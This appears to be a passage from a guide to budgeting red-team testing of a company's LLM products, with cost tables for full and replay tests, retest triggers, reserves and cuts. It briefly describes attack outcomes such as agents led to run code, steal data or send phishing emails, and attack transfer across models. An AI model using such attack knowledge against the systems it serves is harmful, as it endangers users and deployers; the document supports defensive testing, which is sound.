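A change-based rule works only if someone notices the change and judges it correctly. Tests on fixed dates catch some of the changes that people miss or misjudge, such as a forgotten permission or an unannounced provider update. They also catch gradual changes. Ten small edits to a system prompt may each look harmless, but together they can produce a configuration that nobody has tested.

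Attackers also improve while the system stays the same, so a fixed test date gives testers a reason to search again with better methods. To account for better attacks, the scheduled test has to include a new search, since replaying last year's attacks on an unchanged system will mostly reproduce last year's result. A deployer therefore shouldn't copy the Code's exemption of unchanged models from six-monthly reports. The Code can make this exemption because it treats better attack methods as a separate ground for an update.

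If tests run only on fixed dates 13 weeks apart, a change made at a random time goes untested for six and a half weeks on average and for up to 13. The company controls its own prompts, tools and filters, so it should test changes to them before release. It can also test a new model version before switching to it, if the old one remains available under a fixed name.

Evidence from real use can also prompt a retest. After a successful attack, a near miss or a rise in blocked messages, testers should look at the affected configurations without waiting for the next scheduled test. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed a similar idea at a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July, using information from real-world use to complement tests done before release.

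Releasing minor changes together can keep the two kinds of trigger from producing too many tests. If the company makes five small edits to the email assistant's prompt in a month and replays its library after each one, it runs 50 reduced tests across ten configurations, for $31,200. Releasing the edits together cuts this to ten tests, for $6,240. The company should still release urgent security fixes immediately.

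A full test after a change can also replace the next scheduled test of that configuration. Suppose the company tests on the first day of each quarter and adds a new tool to the email assistant in mid-March. A full test of the new version before release can replace the one due on 1 April, as long as nothing else changes before then. A reduced test shouldn't replace a scheduled one, because it includes no search for new attacks.

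## Drawing up the yearly budget

The company now knows what it wants to test and when, so it can add up the cost. The comparison starts with the full list of 48 configurations, rather than the shortened one, to show how much each decision saves. Every input is an assumption that a real company should replace with its own figures.

| Input | Assumed value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared library, software and grader checks (F) | $60,000 | a round number |
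| Each of four test environments (E) | $10,000 | more than the $6,000 person-week priced earlier, because internal systems are harder to copy |
| Staff cost of a full test (s) | $4,000 | about 27 hours at $150 |
| Staff cost of a reduced test (s) | $300 | two hours, once software handles the connection |
| Attacks (n) and repeats (k) | 300 and 3 | 900 attempts per test |
| Price of an attempt (u) | $2 | between about 5 cents for the email assistant and $3.31 for the coding agent |
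| Test rounds a year (R) | 4 | one a quarter |

The 900 attempts cost $1,800, so a full test costs $5,800 and a reduced one $2,100. As a rough check, *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, by the software consultancy Netguru, puts one run of a broad automated test set at more than $1,200. The library, software and environments add $100,000 to every plan.

For simplicity, both kinds of test get the same number of attempts, and some attempts in a full test use new attacks. If each full test needed another 900 attempts, running full tests on everything would cost $345,600 more, but a plan with only 12 full tests would cost $21,600 more.

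### Three plans and what they miss

| Plan | Full tests | Reduced tests | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing: all 48 configurations in every round | 192 | 0 | $1,213,600 |
| Wide replay: 12 full tests once, then three rounds of replay on all 48 | 12 | 144 | $472,000 |
| Narrow replay: the same 12 full tests, then three rounds of replay on those 12 only | 12 | 36 | $245,200 |

The 12 full tests are the ones in the table that covers every pair of settings.

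Full testing would take about 5,120 staff hours, the work of three full-time testers and part of a fourth. It would still miss any weakness that appeared and did harm between two rounds. It would also miss rare weaknesses, since 900 clean attempts show only that the success rate is below about 0.3%, even if the attempts are independent. Kaur found eight existing test suites large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The extra $740,000 or so would not pay for an increase of that size.

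Under wide replay, 36 configurations get no fresh search all year. The other 12 get one in the first round, so if a provider updates a model in April, testers attack the new version only with stored attacks until the following January. Testers can still find a known kind of weakness in any configuration if the library contains a suitable attack. This includes the weakness in the earlier example, which required the medium model, the email assistant and standard safeguards together.

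Narrow replay runs attacks on only 12 of the 48 configurations, so it would miss a vulnerability in any of the other 36 even if the library contained the right attack. Wide replay adds 108 replays for an extra $226,800.

The inventory cut the number of configurations from 48 to 26, which lowers the cost of full testing to $703,200 and of wide replay to $333,400. Narrow replay stays at $245,200. The company's plan has 12 full tests and 12 reduced ones in the first round. If the company then replays its library on the same 24 configurations in each of the other three rounds, it runs 84 reduced tests over the year, and the total cost is $346,000.

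### How the price of an attempt changes the plan

The next table goes back to 48 configurations and changes only the price of an attempt.

| Plan | $0.20 per attempt | $2 per attempt | $20 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing | $902,560 | $1,213,600 | $4,324,000 |
| Wide replay | $219,280 | $472,000 | $2,999,200 |
| Narrow replay | $167,440 | $245,200 | $1,022,800 |

At 20 cents each, the attempts in a test cost $180. A full test costs $4,180, nearly all of it for staff, while a reduced test costs $480. The company should therefore ration staff time by limiting full tests. It can afford to replay its library everywhere, which costs only $51,840 more than narrow replay.

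At $20 per attempt, the attempts alone cost $18,000, and wide replay costs almost $2 million more than narrow replay. The company has to choose which configurations to replay on as carefully as it chooses its full tests. It should also reconsider how many repeats it needs, since running each attack once would cut wide replay to about $1.13 million. A full test now costs only 20% more than a replay, so adding some hours of fresh search to a replay the company is already paying for is comparatively cheap.

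Attempts cost more than staff time in a reduced test once the price per attempt passes 33 cents ($300 of staff time ÷ 900 attempts), and in a full test once it passes $4.44 ($4,000 ÷ 900). At the company's price of $2, staff time is the larger expense in a full test, and attempts are the larger expense in a reduced one.

A company that budgets with a single average price per attempt can miss the best plan. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents in three of the environments and $3.31 in the coding agent. Wide replay would then cost about $313,000 and narrow replay about $196,000. The company could instead replay on every configuration in the three cheap environments and on only three configurations in the coding agent. This would cost about $224,000, which is $28,000 more than narrow replay.

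The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, recommends checking how far an assumption has to move before a different option becomes the best one. GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating* calls an assumption sensitive if a change of 10% to 50% is enough, and very sensitive if a change of less than 10% is enough. Suppose a company with a $500,000 limit chooses wide replay at $472,000. If the price of an attempt rises by 10%, to $2.20, the plan costs $500,080 and no longer fits, so the company should run a pilot before committing to it. Doubling the price of an attempt would add $280,800, which is more than the $191,200 added by doubling every staff and shared cost.

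The planner should budget at today's measured price rather than the 20-cent price, even though tokens keep getting cheaper. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* advises estimators to be wary of optimistic technology forecasts, and longer agent tasks can cancel out a price cut. If the price does fall, the planner should count the difference as a saving then.

### Fixes, retests and upkeep

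The $346,000 covers finding weaknesses but not fixing them. If the company finds 20 weaknesses a year and each takes 12 hours of engineering to fix, the fixes cost $36,000. Retests at $2,400 each (a replay plus two staff hours) add $48,000, for a total of $84,000.

The engineering work to fix weaknesses may come out of another department's budget, but someone has to fund it. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* (2026) reports that customers of Cobalt, which sells security tests, had fixed 38% of the high-risk weaknesses found in their language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of application. A year earlier, Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* put the figure at 21%, so the share fixed may be rising, though the two reports may not count exactly the same weaknesses.

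Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to flaws in the models, which customers often can't repair. In those cases, the budget has to cover limiting the damage, for example by removing the assistant's permission to write to strangers. A short average repair time can also mislead. Customers took an average of 19 days to repair the serious weaknesses they did fix, but Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* interprets this as a sign that organisations were fixing only the easiest ones.

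The cost of maintaining the attack library belongs in F, but first estimates often leave it out. The $60,000 here covers only the initial build, and ten hours of upkeep a month at $150 an hour would add $18,000 a year. Some of that time should go into adding tests for new kinds of harm as well as new attacks. When CAISI extended the AgentDojo test set, it added tasks in which the attacker runs a program on the user's computer, steals data in bulk or sends phishing emails. The original set covered none of these, and CAISI's attacks often succeeded at all three.

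The test software needs upkeep too. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would shut down its evaluation dashboard and the accompanying graders on 30 November 2026. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so a test program that sends one now gets an error. Either change could stop a company's tests from running without affecting the security of its products.

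Most companies can't afford to buy new attacks through a competition. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the new contest, compared with $40,000 in the competition with 13 models. The new contest's prizes alone would use up most of the company's $346,000.

### Sizing the reserve

Some changes will be unplanned, and the retesting rules will require unbudgeted tests for them. Last year's records are the best guide to how many such changes to expect. Suppose the company logged five.

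| Unplanned change last year | Tests at this year's prices | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider redirected the small model's name to a newer model | 4 full, 2 reduced | $27,400 |
| A team added a tool to the email assistant | 4 full, 6 reduced | $35,800 |
| The provider changed a filter around the medium model | 11 reduced | $23,100 |
| A team rewrote the support chat's prompt | 6 reduced | $12,600 |
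| Researchers published a new attack | 100 attempts and 6 staff hours | $1,100 |
| Total | | $100,000 |

A reserve of $100,000 would cover an average year, but it would run out in almost half of all years. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* recommends choosing how confident the organisation wants to be that the reserve will be enough, then setting the reserve at the matching point in the range of possible costs. It doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Many organisations budget for the average, and 70% or 80% confidence is an option for high-risk work.

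If unplanned changes arrive independently at an average of five a year, the company will see seven or fewer in 87% of years. Seven changes at the average cost of $20,000 come to $140,000. Because some changes cost much more than others, a budget of that size would be enough in about 79% of years, close to the 80% level.

Five changes in one year of records are consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 a year, so the company should recalculate as it collects more data. Changes may also come in clusters, for instance if a team has to rewrite its prompts for a new model. GAO warns that ignoring such links makes the range of possible costs look too narrow.

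The budget should include a separate check for model retirements, because one can be announced and take effect between two quarterly rounds. Anthropic retired eight models on its own platform in 2026, six of them with 60 to 62 days' notice, while a quarter lasts about 91 days. OpenAI's notice periods are longer, but it allows exceptions when safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

The company can budget for some model retirements in the plan instead of the reserve, because Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date was 15 October 2026, so a company that still uses it should budget for a replacement now. If the replacement is only a few weeks away, the company can postpone that model's yearly full tests until the new version arrives and avoid paying for them twice.

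A central manager should hold the reserve and release it as changes happen. If each product team sets aside enough for its own bad year, the company will save too much, because the teams are unlikely to all have a bad year at once. GAO cites research in which funding every project at the 80% confidence level put the whole portfolio above the 95% confidence level.

With these additions, the year's budget is as follows.

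| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shared library, software and grader checks | $60,000 |
| Four test environments | $40,000 |
| 12 full tests | $69,600 |
| 84 reduced tests | $176,400 |
| Upkeep of the library and software | $18,000 |
| Fixing and retesting 20 weaknesses | $84,000 |
| Reserve for unplanned changes | $140,000 |
| **Total** | **$588,000** |

The total is 70% higher than the formula's $346,000.

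### Dividing the cost between product teams

Suppose a separate team runs each of the four environments. *SFFAS 4* (2017), FASAB's accounting standard for US federal agencies, prefers tracing costs directly where practical, then assigning them by cause and effect, and only then dividing up the rest on a reasonable and consistent basis. The company can trace the cost of each environment and test to a team. That leaves $78,000 in costs to assign for the library, software, grader checks and upkeep.

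The FinOps Foundation's *Allocation*, a guide to managing technology spending, describes even, proportional and fixed splits. The table applies all three, with amounts rounded to the nearest $100. The fixed shares are percentages the teams might agree on at the start of the year, based on risk.

| Team | Own environment and tests | Even split of $78,000 | In proportion to test costs | Fixed shares (40, 20, 30 and 10%) |
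|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | $108,800 | $19,500 | $31,300 | $31,200 |
| Support chat | $67,800 | $19,500 | $18,300 | $15,600 |
| Coding agent | $63,100 | $19,500 | $16,800 | $23,400 |
| Document search | $46,300 | $19,500 | $11,500 | $7,800 |

An even split is simple, but it charges the low-risk document search as much as the email assistant. A proportional split looks fairer, but a team can lower its share by testing less or by leaving configurations off the inventory. Charging each team a fixed percentage of the shared costs avoids that incentive, though the teams may argue about the percentages.

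The company could also pay the $78,000 centrally, which the FinOps Foundation describes as a common choice for organisations new to managing these costs. This is probably the best option for a company of this size, because the sum is small and the library becomes more useful as more teams contribute to it.

Charging teams directly for their own tests shows them what a new option costs. If the email team added a third reasoning setting on the large and medium models, it would create four more configurations, and four replays a year on each would cost $33,600. The team might still want the setting, but would have to weigh it against that price. The security team should decide how many tests each product needs, so that a product team can't save money by skipping them.

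### What to cut first

If money runs short, the company should first check the inventory again for unused and duplicate configurations, since removing them loses no useful evidence. Any further cuts mean accepting some risk. The savings in the table are based on making the cuts in order.

| Cut | Saving | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the support chat and document search twice a year instead of four times | $37,800 | a new weakness there may go unnoticed for six months |
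| 2. In the remaining replays, run each attack twice instead of three times | $39,600 | an attack that works half the time has a 25% chance of failing every run, up from 12.5% |
| 3. Stop replaying on email and coding configurations that differ from a fully tested one only in reasoning | $30,000 | the occasional case where reasoning matters |
| 4. Replace the document search's full tests with replays | $12,900 | fresh search on the lowest-risk system |
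| 5. Replace the email assistant's and coding agent's full tests with replays | $30,100 | fresh search on the highest-risk systems |

The first three cuts save $107,400 and keep all 12 full tests. The fifth saves only about 5% of the original budget and would leave the two most dangerous systems with no search for new attacks, so it should come last. The best order for the cuts depends on the price per attempt. At 20 cents, the first cut would save only $8,640, and the company would do better to shorten its reports or automate more of the set-up.

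If the budget covers only a few fresh searches, the most robust model in the email assistant is a good choice for them, because CAISI notes that attacks that work on it tend to carry over to weaker models. Attacks can also carry over between environments, though this isn't guaranteed. Those that CAISI's red team developed for an office workspace also worked in simulated travel, banking and team-chat environments, but attacks on GPT-5 later failed in a new environment.

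The company shouldn't spend the money set aside for fixes and retests on more testing, since finding more weaknesses doesn't improve security if they go unfixed. It also shouldn't cut ordinary security tests. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* reports that organisations often leave infrastructure, programming interfaces and software-release systems untested because of cost, although attackers still target them. For example, a flaw in the mail server could expose every inbox without any attack on the model.

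### Signs that the budget is failing

If every test passes, the systems may be secure, but an outdated attack library or a faulty grader would produce the same result. Even at the 0.5% rate at which attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, 900 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. If all 96 planned tests pass, testers should run the same attacks on a configuration with a known weakness. If the tests miss that weakness too, the company has been paying for tests that don't work.

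**The attack set never changes.** The planner can check when someone last added an attack and when a new attack last succeeded. If both dates are more than a couple of rounds old, the upkeep money is probably being spent on other things.

A yearly total can hide busy weeks. A new version of the medium model needs five full tests and six reduced ones, which take about 145 hours. One tester would need more than three and a half weeks, which is too long if the provider gives two weeks' notice. Teams under pressure may then release the version untested. The company can train a second person or arrange outside help in advance, and pay for either from the reserve.

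**Findings go unfixed.** Cobalt found that the best performers take 10 days to fix half of their high-risk weaknesses, while the slowest group takes 249. Managers may not know which group they are in, since 57% of the executives in Cobalt's survey said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of security practitioners agreed. A company should therefore calculate its own repair time from its records. If its list of open weaknesses grows every quarter, it should move money from testing to repairs.

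### Questions for a reviewer

GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate* asks for estimates that are comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. For a security-testing budget, a reviewer could ask:

- Does the list of configurations match recent usage records, and who checked that the deleted ones no longer respond?
- Which configurations will nobody attack this year, and who accepted that risk?
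- Which inputs come from invoices or a pilot, and which are guesses?
- Does the price of an attempt include the attacker, the grader and failed runs?
- How far would that price have to rise before the company needed a different plan?
- How many hours of fresh search will the highest-risk systems get?
- What would a clean result allow the company to claim, and are there enough attempts to support it?
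- Who pays for fixes, and has the company set aside money to retest them?
- How many unplanned changes did the company have last year, and how much of the reserve did they use?
- How far was last year's estimate from the actual cost, and why?
- Has anyone outside the testing team estimated the largest items independently?
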